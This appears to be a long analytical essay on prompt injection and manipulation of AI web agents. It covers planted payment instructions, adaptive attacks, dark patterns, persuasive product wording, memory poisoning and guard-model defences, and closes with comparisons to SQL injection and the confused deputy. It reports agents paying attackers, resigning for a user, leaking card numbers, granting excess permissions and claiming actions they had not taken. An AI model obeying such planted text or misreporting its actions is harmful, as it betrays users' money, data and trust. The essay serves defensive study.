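Planted instructions are now common enough for researchers to collect in bulk. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Perplexity, started with about 1.15 million suspicious pages that a browser agent in public use had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They removed duplicates and had three language models vote on whether each page contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent. The vote identified 58,036 such pages. That is 5.3 per cent of pages that had already looked suspicious, so it does not measure how common such instructions are on the web as a whole.

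Most of these instructions are crude. In about a quarter of the collection, the planted text is in a different language from the page around it, typically English on a page in another language. This suggests that some attackers paste the same text wherever they can. When the researchers tried a sample unchanged on agents running seven different models, between 0.5 and 4 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

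VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports that Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, documented 22 prompt injection techniques on live pages in March 2026. One page contained instructions meant to get an advertisement past an AI ad reviewer, which Unit 42 believed was the first observed attempt of its kind.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026), the security company Zscaler described pages designed to make agents pay. The attacker invented a Python package and filled a page with the terms a programmer would search for when the package failed to install. An agent helping that programmer might find the page, where the attacker had used hidden text and metadata to tell it that buying a three-dollar licence key would fix the error, and to provide a payment link. The page also accepted about 0.0012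 ether, a cryptocurrency, and then displayed a fake key. Human visitors saw payment options too, so the page could also defraud them.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit and tested it in a sandbox with each of 26 models. Four of them paid: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, told SC Media that the small price may be deliberate, because it would fall within the limits users typically set for their agents.

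A second page imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments, and contained hidden instructions for models to rank it as the official site. GPT-5.4 accepted the page as official in one version of the test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. Supplying the real site for comparison was an effective defence here, since no model then accepted the fake one.

Zscaler has little evidence that the payment page has worked outside the laboratory. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects that those payments came from earlier schemes. The finding does show that someone is trying to get agents to pay them, and that some models would do so if they reached the page and could make payments.

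### How far training has helped

Early training against prompt injection did not help much in *WASP*. OpenAI had trained o1 to rank instructions by their source, with text from tools such as a web browser ranked lowest, but planted text still diverted it in 86 per cent of tests. A simpler measure, adding a warning about instructions in web pages to GPT-4o's system prompt, did better and reduced diversions from 43 to 23 per cent.

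Developers have since trained their models on much harder attacks. TechInformed describes one from OpenAI's work on hardening Atlas, in which an automated attacker put an email in the user's inbox telling the agent to send a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on her behalf. After an update, the system flagged the email. OpenAI said that the nature of prompt injection makes it "challenging" to guarantee that future attacks will fail.

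No attack on Claude Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's report on the model's system card, in which Anthropic describes its safety tests. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5 per cent of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic had released a newer model, Opus 5.5, by September 2026.

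Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a good result, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If each scenario is an independent test and the true rate is 2.3 per cent, all 129 attacks would still fail about one time in twenty. The scenarios are also Anthropic's own, and real attackers may find others.

OpenAI's recent statements are harder to compare. The company describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this doesn't show how often attacks still succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 seldom failed against attacks made directly in the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. Web agents face the second kind of attack, so a low failure rate in chat is weak evidence of how the same model will perform in a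 browser.

How often attacks succeed depends on the type of agent, even when the model stays the same. VentureBeat compared results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, 200 attempts produced no successful attack. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases, or 57.1 per cent with additional safeguards.

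### What a success rate means over many attempts

The difference between one attempt and 200 follows partly from arithmetic. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. When the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attack attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The chance passes 50 per cent after 69 attempts.

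Attempts are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help you predict the next, and attacks on agents often fail this condition. Suppose a developer tests 100 scenarios, and the attack always works in one and never works in the other 99. The success rate is 1 per cent whether the attacker gets one attempt per scenario or a hundred. Something like this probably happened with Opus 4.6. At 17.8 per cent per attempt, independent attempts would have a success rate of 79 per cent after eight attempts and practically 100 per cent after 200. The measured rate reached 79 per cent only at the 200th attempt, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

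An attacker who studies each failure, however, can make the next attempt more likely to succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) found that attackers who adapt can bypass published defences that hold against fixed attack texts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on browser agents. They started with attacks from live websites and gave another model up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. After each failure, this model received an analysis of what had gone wrong and rewrote the text. The table compares some of the results with those expected from independent attempts at the original success rate.

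| Model running the agent | Success at first attempt | Expected within 64 attempts if independent | Measured within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |

How well a model resisted the first attempt was a poor guide to how well it resisted an attacker who could adapt. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 looked almost equally safe at the first attempt, and Sonnet 5 looked worse than both, but Sonnet 5 was by far the hardest to fool once the attacker could adapt. Differences in training are a likely reason, although the experiment was not designed to isolate them.

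Successful attacks here include those that make the agent give a false answer. When the attack had to make the agent change something, such as a file or a message, the success rate fell to 8 per cent for Sonnet 5 and 29 per cent for GPT-5.5 but stayed above 80 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2. The stronger models therefore resisted the more dangerous attacks better, though 8 per cent is still high for an agent with access to someone's mailbox.

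A published attack success rate may already include repeated attempts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* gives a rate of 1 per cent for an earlier version of Anthropic's browser extension. Anthropic says the attacker in its tests of the extension tried and combined many techniques known to work, so it would be wrong to use this 1 per cent in the formula as the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

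An attacker can target many agents with one piece of text on a web page. If 10,000 agents read the same comment and the average success rate is 1 per cent, the expected number of successes is 100, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if most of those agents run on the same model, the attempts will tend to succeed or fail together. The comment may then affect almost nobody, or it may affect thousands of people before the developer notices.

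### Screening pages before the agent acts

Developers can also have a second model look for planted instructions. Harmless pages contain instructions too, so a detector that treats every command as an attack would raise too many false alarms to be useful. Researchers can train and test detectors on BrowseSafe, a collection of 14,719 pages that includes both attacks and harmless distractions. Its attacks are synthetic, however, so a detector that scores well on them might not do as well on real ones.

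Its successor, *BrowseSafe++*, consists of 38,675 pairs of pages, mostly with attacks from live websites. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains the planted text, so a detector cannot score well by learning that attacks tend to appear on certain kinds of site. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used the pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model that costs about 18 cents per 1,000 pages to run. Given a page's source code, it caught about 98 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.35 per cent of clean pages. It wrongly flagged 6 to 7 per cent when it read clean pages in the other text formats that agents use. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate of the general-purpose models, flagged about 14 per cent of clean pages.

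Half the pages in the test contained attacks, but far fewer do on the web, so even a false-alarm rate of 1.35 per cent causes trouble. If one page in 1,000 has a planted instruction, BrowseSafe-Guard would catch about ten attacks in 10,000 pages and raise about 135 false alarms. A user who had to deal with 13 false alarms for every real attack might soon approve everything.

An agent's own model may not reliably screen out attacks, because a model that can recognise an attack may still obey it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed the planted text, the same model had identified the page as an attack in the other test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the text on about 20 per cent of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2 per cent. Models that followed the text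 did not always complete the attacker's goal. In the experiment with adapted attacks, Sonnet 5 completed it in only 2 per cent of first attempts.

These results favour giving the safety check to a separate model, as Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose in *WebAgentGuard*. They argue that an agent busy with a task prioritises following instructions over checking whether they are safe. Their guard runs alongside the agent and receives the same page, as both text and screenshot. The agent's next action goes ahead only if the guard approves the page or the user overrules the guard. The guard takes two to three seconds and the agents they timed took at least five, so it adds little or no delay.

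Chen, Cao and colleagues trained the guard on pages that GPT-5 had written in 230 visual styles, some with unrelated instructions inserted. They tested it with two agents on simulated versions of Amazon, Booking and the BBC. Without the guard, attacks succeeded 84 to 97 per cent of the time against an agent running on Gemini 2.0 Pro and 17 to 37 per cent of the time against one using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the guard, the rates were between 0 and 2 per cent. The agents completed slightly fewer harmless tasks with the guard, mainly in shopping, but recovered part of the loss when a user could confirm once that a flagged page was safe.

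The guard was less accurate on attacks from other researchers' collections, where the larger version caught between 88 and 94 per cent. In some misses, the guard noted the planted instruction early in its written reasoning, then lost track of it and passed the page as clean.

The guard also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to fool both models at once. Chen, Cao and colleagues tested this with one fixed instruction telling the guard to report the page as safe. It mostly backfired, because the obvious command made the page easier to recognise as an attack. But they did not test an attacker who could watch the guard's decisions and revise the text, and revision raised the success rate against GPT-5.5 from 0.5 to 65 per cent. Text that looks like helpful advice about the user's task might also be harder to detect than the unrelated instructions in the guard's training data.

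Screening and training are still worthwhile because they stop most of the crude attacks now on the web and make other attacks harder. The acceptable level of remaining risk depends on what the agent can do. Vardanyan considers even a minimal failure rate unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking, which supports his case for limits in program code outside the model. The same rate would matter much less for a page summariser with no logins.

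## Misleading an agent without giving it instructions

A slanted description, a pre-ticked box or a false telephone number can change what an agent does. None of these contains an instruction, so a filter that looks for planted instructions will miss them. They are also ordinary features of the web, so it is hard to say when they amount to an attack. In most experiments, agents respond to them strongly, though not always more strongly than people do.

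### Slanted wording and false authority

One added line of text can change what an agent buys. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave agents running on 17 models a choice between two similar products in an online shop. They sometimes added a line under one product's title saying, for example, that it was a best seller or the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site. The Wirecutter line had the largest effect.

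When thirty people made the same choices, an added line made them 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose the product, compared with 37.2 points for the most susceptible agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The added lines influenced nine of the 17 models less than they influenced people, contrary to Cherep and colleagues' conclusion that agents are more susceptible than people on every measure. Several of those nine models mostly bought whichever product had the higher rating, so the added line had little effect on their choices. When the experimenters made the ratings and prices equal, the line's effect on OpenAI's o3 rose from 8 points to 48, and its effect on GPT-4o reached 62. They did not test people with equal ratings and prices.

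The endorsements in that experiment were made up, but true statements can also shift an agent's choice. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displayed eight products at a time. They recorded what three models bought over 200 trials, then told another model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buyer without inventing any features. When they repeated the trials, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

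The same models were slightly less likely to choose a product labelled "Sponsored" and much more likely to choose one labelled "Overall Pick", an endorsement they had no means of checking. A product's 10 per cent chance of selection fell to 8 or 9 per cent with the "Sponsored" label and rose to between 20 and 43 per cent with the "Overall Pick" label.

Suppose a traveller asks her agent to book a hotel for a work trip, and two hotels near the station have the same price and rating. Both have quiet rooms, desks and early breakfasts. Hotel A used to describe itself as "a friendly hotel with 40 comfortable rooms", but now mentions the quiet rooms, the desks and breakfast from six o'clock. Hotel B's description still mentions none of these. The agent compares the two pages, finds three reasons to prefer Hotel A and books it, and everything it tells the traveller about its choice is true.

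Allouah and colleagues analysed their results with a logit model, a standard way to turn the attractiveness of several options into probabilities. With two options it becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ),

where *d* is how much more attractive Hotel A is to the agent than Hotel B. If the hotels start level, *d* is 0 and each gets half the bookings. Suppose the new description adds 0.4 to *d*. In a shop with eight equally attractive products, a push of that size would raise one product's share by about 5 points, which is close to the average gains for two of the three models. Here it raises Hotel A's share from 50 to 60 per cent, and Hotel B loses a fifth of its bookings.

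If the agent had strongly preferred Hotel B, with *d* at −3, the same rewrite would have raised the chance of it choosing Hotel A only from 5 to 7 per cent. Wording therefore matters most between close options, as it did when Cherep and colleagues equalised ratings and prices. The traveller loses nothing if the hotels are equivalent, but she is worse off if Hotel B is better in some way that neither page mentions.

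### Deceptive page design

Dark patterns are interface designs that deceive or manipulate people into choices they did not intend. A shop might add a warranty to the basket without being asked, or make the button that accepts all cookies large and blue while hiding the one that rejects them. Designers created these patterns for people, but agents now encounter them too.

In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal with 14 dark patterns that they could switch on and off. They ran six agents, all using GPT-4o, on 88 combinations of a task and a single pattern, three times each. The pattern worked 41 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 12 per cent for Agent-E to 72 per cent for Skyvern, a commercial agent.

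The agents that were best at their tasks were also the most susceptible. One reason is that weak agents often get stuck before the checkout and never get the chance to buy the warranty. But Agent-E fell for the pattern in only 28 per cent of the tasks it finished, compared with 77 per cent for Browser Use, so getting stuck can't be the whole explanation. Ersoy and colleagues suggest that capable agents prioritise finishing the task and get past a pop-up by the quickest route, which is often to accept whatever it offers.

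Two studies compared how susceptible agents and people are to dark patterns, and reached different conclusions. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents and 200 people on generated websites that contained dark patterns. The patterns worked on people 31 per cent of the time and on agents 60 to 79 per cent of the time. Results on copies of real websites were similar. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) inserted dark patterns into 55 live consumer websites and tested five agents and 29 people. People fell for about 33 per cent of the patterns and agents for 32 to 38 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

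People did about equally well in both studies, but the results for agents differed. An agent running on GPT-5 fell for 71 per cent of the patterns in *DECEPTICON* and 32 per cent in *SusBench*, though the studies used different software around the model. The gap was widest for social proof (claims that an item is popular), which worked on the GPT-5 agent 89 per cent of the time in *DECEPTICON* and 7 per cent in *SusBench*. The wording of the tasks may account for much of this, because a claim of popularity has more influence when the user has left the choice open. *DECEPTICON* included requests such as buying the best air fryer, which leave the agent to decide what "best" means, whereas *SusBench* used instructions specific enough that the agent would not need to ask a question.

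More capable models are not necessarily harder to mislead. Cuvin and colleagues tested four sizes of the same model, Qwen-2.5-VL, and found that dark patterns succeeded 39 per cent of the time with the smallest and 74 per cent with the largest. Allowing Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason more had a similar effect. In one test, a pop-up urged the agent to buy a particular air fryer before it sold out. When allowed only a little reasoning, the model dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer. When allowed more, it closed the pop-up but later reconsidered it as a possible sign of a good product, and bought the advertised one. Larger models also completed more tasks, so some of the increase with size may be because they encountered more of the dark patterns.

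More recent models avoid the obvious tricks but miss others. Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, found that GPT-5.1 was good at ignoring pop-ups and banners but consistently failed to notice when a link led to a different site or when the checkout total did not match the prices of the items. In one example, the total was 20 per cent too high. GPT-5.1 still missed these problems even when it was instructed to check the total and stop if the numbers did not add up.

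Page layout can also lead an agent to give away more access than a task needs. In *Visual Authority Drift*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks such as sharing a photo, where the page offered a narrow permission, a broad one or none. They changed how the options were presented but kept their wording and effect the same. When the page both highlighted the broad permission and selected it in advance, an agent running on GPT-6 Luna completed every task but chose the narrow permission only 40 per cent of the time. Two open models chose it even less often, at 12 and 26 per cent. A user who checked only whether her friend had received the photo would not notice the extra access.

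### Harmful steps that look like part of the task

A customer satisfaction survey might end with a prize draw that asks for a bank card number. The request is an instruction only in the sense that any form label is, and it does not tell the agent to abandon its task. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) call attacks of this type AgentBait in *When Bots Take the Bait* and tested them on five open-source agents, including Browser Use, Skyvern and Agent-E.

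They combined five means of persuasion (a trusted identity, urgency, popularity, a reward, and an extra step in the workflow) with four harmful results, such as granting an unnecessary permission or disclosing a card number. They placed each combination in five settings, including online shopping and job applications, and varied how plainly it conflicted with what the agent knew and what the user wanted. This produced 500 test pages. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's log showed it choosing the harmful action, for example by typing in the test card number.

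The attacks succeeded in 67.5 per cent of tests on average. The rate was about 54 per cent when the harmful step plainly conflicted with the user's request. It rose to 81 per cent when the user had asked for the step but something about the setting was false, such as when an agent enters the correct details on a fake copy of the intended website. In that case, the agent can't detect the attack by comparing the step with the user's goal, because the step serves that goal.

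In an experiment with a course registration form, the accompanying text affected how often agents took a harmful step at the end. Without any persuasion, they took it in 55 per cent of runs. A line presenting the step as necessary to complete registration for the user's course raised this to 78 per cent, whereas a line naming a different course lowered it to 48 per cent. Agents told that the extra steps were optional still took the harmful step in 65 per cent of runs.

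Signs of authority also made agents easier to mislead. When Wu and colleagues removed words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from the pages that relied on a trusted identity, the attacks' success rate fell by an average of 14.3 per cent. In one task, Agent-E first justified the action in its log as complying with government regulations. Without the word "government" on the page, it wrote that it should not disclose personal information.

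The agents' safety training protected card numbers and similar data much better than permissions, such as access to the camera. Requests for the data succeeded 56 per cent of the time, and requests for permissions succeeded 81 per cent of the time. When Wu and colleagues inserted the most effective attacks into copies of pages from 26 real websites, the success rate was about 12 percentage points lower, mostly because the agents had trouble operating the more complicated pages.

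All five agents ran on GPT-4o, so the exact rates may not apply to current models. But newer models are still vulnerable. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-6, against an attacker who posed as one of the user's contacts over several messages. The attacker succeeded against every model, at rates of 17 to 84 per cent in the Chinese-language tests. The agents could have verified the contact's identity but did so in fewer than 32 per cent of cases. Adding a warning to their instructions made the agents more often claim to have taken actions they had not taken.

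### False facts that resurface later

An agent that remembers what it has read can repeat a false statement long after the user has closed the page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a phishing page that lists a false telephone number for the user's bank. Even if the agent recognises the page as phishing, it may remember the number without that judgement. When the user asks weeks later how to reach her bank, the agent may give her the attacker's number.

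Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the conditions for this attack but did not carry it out. Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, and Comet all drew on earlier conversations when answering questions in a new tab. When asked which animals a fictional Alice liked, Comet combined the contents of several test pages into one list. A malicious page in the set could have added an animal to that list. When they asked ChatGPT in Atlas to keep two labelled tabs separate, it sometimes mixed in information from pages they had visited earlier.

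A false phone number from a phishing site can mislead an agent without any instruction. It looks like any other phone number, and by the time it does harm, there may be no suspicious page for a filter to examine. An agent could protect the user only by storing each fact with its source and checking that source again before repeating the fact. Roesner and Kohlbrenner therefore recommend that browsers keep a reliable record of where an agent's information came from.

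A separate project at the same university showed that attackers can also plant instructions in an agent's memory. *Bad Memory*, a July 2026 paper by Gadgil, Roesner and colleagues, examined agents that keep notes in files between sessions. According to the summary in UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*, attackers could use text planted in those files to attack both the current session and later ones, though results varied by system, model and the attacker's aim. A scan of the files has some chance of finding such text because it resembles an instruction, but it would not detect a false phone number.

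### Where advertising ends and attack begins

Sellers have always tried to influence buyers, so a definition of attack that covered every description written to please an agent would be too broad to be useful. Four criteria might separate attacks from ordinary persuasion: whether the content is false, whether it is concealed from the user, whether it targets agents, and whether the user would object if she knew about the influence. The table applies these criteria to things a hotel might do.

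| What the hotel does | False? | Concealed from the user? | Aimed at agents? | Would she object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its description truthfully to suit agents | No | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Claims an award it never won | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gives true room sizes in text that only agents receive | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Ticks a paid breakfast in advance at checkout | No | No | No | Yes |

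A test based on **falsehood** would cover the invented award but not the ticked breakfast box, which states nothing false. It would also cover an honest hotel whose listed breakfast hours were out of date.

**Concealment** was an easier criterion to apply when the user read the page herself. When an agent reads it for her, she may see none of the page, so even the largest print is hidden from her in practice. If the criterion means text she could not have seen by looking at the page, it includes the harmless room sizes and misses the award.

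Whether content targets agents is a poor test of whether it misleads them. A hotel that lists its facilities clearly for agents may be helping the traveller, and most dark patterns that mislead agents were already on the web to mislead people.

Asking whether the user would object sorts all four cases correctly, and researchers already use a similar test. Ersoy and colleagues quote a definition of "sneaking" as hiding information so that users take an action "they would likely object to". The test also fits the definition of an attack on reasoning, which depends on what the user would authorise.

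For this test, the traveller's objection has to be to the means of influence and not to the result, because they might object to any advertising at all, or regret a booking only because it rained. Users also differ, so an agent may have to ask them what they would accept. Ersoy and colleagues point out that some users will accept cookies for a faster website and others will not.

She might also object to influence that is nobody's fault. In experiments by Allouah and colleagues, all three models favoured products in the top row of the page. A traveller who learned that her agent had picked a hotel for its position in a list would be annoyed mainly with the agent. Calling something an attack therefore also requires reason to think that somebody intended the influence. Cuvin and colleagues likewise make intent central to their definition of a dark pattern, to distinguish it from poor design.

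It is often impossible to tell from a page whether it was meant to mislead. A highlighted button for broad permissions may be a trick, or the designer may think that most people want that option. Wang, Luo and colleagues note that such designs can have the same consequences as an attack even when nobody can identify one. A similar problem arises if the hotel tests a thousand true descriptions on a popular model and keeps the one that wins the most bookings. That description may mention the desks, which gives the agent a reason to book. But if it wins because the model happens to favour certain wording, the traveller has grounds to object, though she would need to see the hotel's test results to know this.

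### Whether a defence can detect ordinary-looking influence

Warnings in the agent's instructions help only a little. When Ersoy and colleagues told agents exactly which dark pattern to expect and how to avoid it, the patterns still worked 43 per cent of the time. Cuvin and colleagues had a separate model examine each page and point out the suspicious element, which reduced the patterns' effectiveness by an average of 28.6 per cent. This worked best against visible pressure, such as countdown timers, and much less well against misleading wording.

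An agent can also spot a trick and still fall for it because it reasons badly. In one test, a form asked whether the user opposed not allowing the site to share her data. The agent recognized the double negative as deceptive and worked out that choosing "oppose" meant allowing the sharing. It was trying to refuse, but it chose that answer anyway.

Checking the agent's action against the user's request has worked better than judging the page. Wang, Luo and colleagues had the agent copy out the permission options as plain text and gave them to a second copy of the model, which never saw the layout. The second copy only had to work out which permission the task needed, not whether the design was manipulative. If the two disagreed, both reconsidered, and the second copy made the final choice. On the most misleading pages, the share of correct permissions rose from 12–40 per cent to 96–100 per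 cent, with almost no loss of completed tasks.

Wu and colleagues defended against AgentBait in a similar way. Their module compares the page with facts the agent already has, such as the correct address for a job application, and compares each planned action with what the user's goal permits. It reduced attack success by as much as 78.1 per cent and added 7.7 per cent to the running time. An inflated total at checkout should be even easier to detect, since an ordinary program can add up the prices. A model that reads the page can still make mistakes in these checks, but the attacker has to do more than make the page persuasive.

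None of this helps the traveller choose between two hotels, because both bookings fit her request and both descriptions are true. Removing the page layout does not remove the influence, which comes from the wording. Allouah and colleagues found that even the effects of position and endorsement labels persisted when the models received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

Developers can still measure the weakness by showing an agent two versions of a page that differ in a single feature. Cherep and colleagues did this by adding lines of text, and *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) does the same with honest and misleading charts. The results could guide an agent's training by showing how easily a certain kind of content sways it, but they cannot establish whether a given hotel's description is manipulative.

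The user can reduce the problem by saying what she wants. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user did not trust expert recommendations, invented endorsements had almost no effect. But when they told agents that she valued such recommendations highly, the agents almost always chose the product with the invented endorsement.

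## Comparison with earlier changes in computer security

Since the 1970s, engineers have several times had to revise their view of what an attacker can fool. Those episodes can be compared with attacks on web agents by what the attacker fooled, which boundary was missing, what fixed the fault, and how long the fix took.

### False information as an attack

On August 25, 2000, several news organisations published a false press release saying that the chief executive of Emulex, a Californian technology company, had resigned and that the company was lowering its reported earnings. According to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001), Mark Jakob had emailed the release from a college computer to Internet Wire, a distribution service where he used to work, and had pretended to act for Emulex. Within 16 minutes of the release being republished, the share price fell from $103.94 to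 $43.00, which cut the company's market value by $2.2 billion. Nasdaq halted trading, the hoax was discovered, and the shares closed that day at $105.75. A judge later sentenced Jakob to 44 months in prison.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2000) used the case of Jakob, who did not need to break into any computer, to argue that a third wave of network attacks had begun. The first wave was physical and targeted wires and electronics. The second was syntactic and exploited the operating logic of computers, for example through software flaws. The third is semantic and exploits the meaning that people give to content. Schneier predicted that semantic attacks would become more serious than the first two kinds.

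He took the three categories from Martin Libicki, a defence analyst, whose 1994 essay *The Mesh and the Net* described them as levels of attack on a network. Libicki wrote that casual observers ranked physical attacks as the greatest risk and semantic attacks as the least, but that the true order might be the reverse. In a later essay, *What Is Information Warfare?*, he defined a system under semantic attack as one that appears to work correctly but gives answers "at variance with reality".

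That is close to the definition of an attack on an agent's reasoning, but Libicki was thinking mainly of programs that receive false data, such as one that shuts down a reactor because someone has fed its sensors false signs of an earthquake. Schneier was thinking mainly of people who read false statements. A web agent fits both descriptions because it is a program that reads what people write for one another.

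Libicki was not very worried, because he expected that by the time vulnerable systems existed, engineers would have added safeguards such as digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and enough human oversight to catch obvious fakes. Schneier thought signatures would not be enough. A signature could have exposed the Emulex release, because the lie depended on a false sender, but it would not protect against a slanted description that really comes from the hotel.

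Schneier also claimed that computers are less able than people to detect false input, because they cannot look for corroboration as people instinctively do. His evidence was that the investors who lost the most in the Emulex hoax had placed automatic sell orders. Such an order takes effect when the share price falls to a set level, regardless of why it fell.

A web agent can open the company's own website, search for an official filing or ask the user, so Schneier's claim about what computers can do is out of date, but his worry about what they do in practice still applies. When an attacker posed as one of the user's contacts in the social engineering tests, the agents usually failed to verify the contact's identity, though they could have. An agent also has to check with an independent source. An agent looking for a second report of the Emulex resignation would have found several, all copied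 from the same release.

In January 2026, Schneier returned to the subject in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay written with Barath Raghavan. They call current models "far more gullible than people" and say that models lack an interruption reflex, the habit of stopping to reconsider when something feels wrong. A drive-through worker who is unsure about a strange request can ask the manager, whereas a model tends to decide for itself.

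The essay offers examples but no measurements, and experiments comparing agents with people on deceptive page design and invented endorsements gave more mixed results. People also sometimes fail to use the reflex. Internet Wire's staff, for example, could have called Emulex before publishing. Schneier and Raghavan regard agents' lack of this reflex as an engineering deficiency, which suggests that developers can add it. A browser agent that asks before sending a message already has a crude version.

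A trading halt limited the damage to Emulex, and it didn't require anyone to know whether the press release was true. The halt came too late for investors whose automatic orders had already gone through.

### SQL injection and the boundary that models lack

In 1994, Libicki thought that most data could do little harm to a well-designed computer, because programs act and data "is only acted upon". Websites use a language called SQL to send commands to their databases. SQL injection, which became publicly known later in the 1990s, showed how easily an attacker could turn data into a command.

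Suppose the shop's staff can search for orders by surname, and the programmer builds each command by pasting the surname between two quotation marks. For a customer called Smith, the database receives:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

It returns Smith's orders. For a customer called O'Brien, it receives:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

The apostrophe in the name closes the quotation early. The database reads the surname as O, parses the rest as part of the command and reports an error. An attacker would follow the apostrophe with valid SQL, such as a condition true of every order, to make the database return every customer's orders.

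A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer writes the command with a gap in it and sends the surname separately:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

The database fixes the structure of the command before it uses the surname, so it treats whatever someone types only as a surname. O'Brien's orders now appear, and the attacker's text becomes a search for a customer with that surname. The programmer does not have to guess what attackers might write, because no wording can change the command.

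Prompt injection may not have a similar cure. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. In his example, a recruitment system tells a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. Developers can label the CV as data, but the model still predicts its next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. Nothing in that process corresponds to the gap in the SQL command.

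On this argument, marking outside text and training a model to prefer its developer's instructions both try to add a distinction the technology lacks. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and not to use a language model where the remaining risk would be intolerable.

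His argument is a strong reason not to expect a guarantee from current models, but it is weaker as a prediction of how often attacks will succeed. A model that predicts tokens can still learn to treat text differently according to its source, and the results for Claude Opus 5's browser agent suggest that training has helped. Schneier and Raghavan say that nobody knows how much of the weakness is inherent in language models and how much comes from how developers train them. A future design might carry instructions and outside text in separate channels.

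Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would protect an agent less than it protects a database. An agent reading a review of a kettle must decide whether to believe it, whereas a database only compares a surname entered by a user with its records.

### The confused deputy

David C would rather compare a model to a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

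Customers there could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler would write debugging notes to any file the customer named. It also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer, who had no permission to change the billing file, named it as the place for his debugging notes, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records.

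Hardy explains why the obvious repairs failed. Blocking the compiler from writing to the billing file would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed, along with any added later. Blocking it from putting notes anywhere in the directory would have stopped people who had a legitimate reason to want them there. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file grew until they needed 14 logical operators. The engineers then let the compiler specify whether it was using its own authority or the customer's, but soon found that some applications needed more than two kinds of authority.

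Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two parties and could not keep the two separate. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies another for the file that should receive his notes. The customer has no capability for the billing file and so cannot supply one, which means the compiler no longer has to check whether a request is proper.

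Some of this carries over to web agents. In the forum example, the customer could let her agent only read one order page and post one reply, so a stranger's post could not send the agent to her mailbox.

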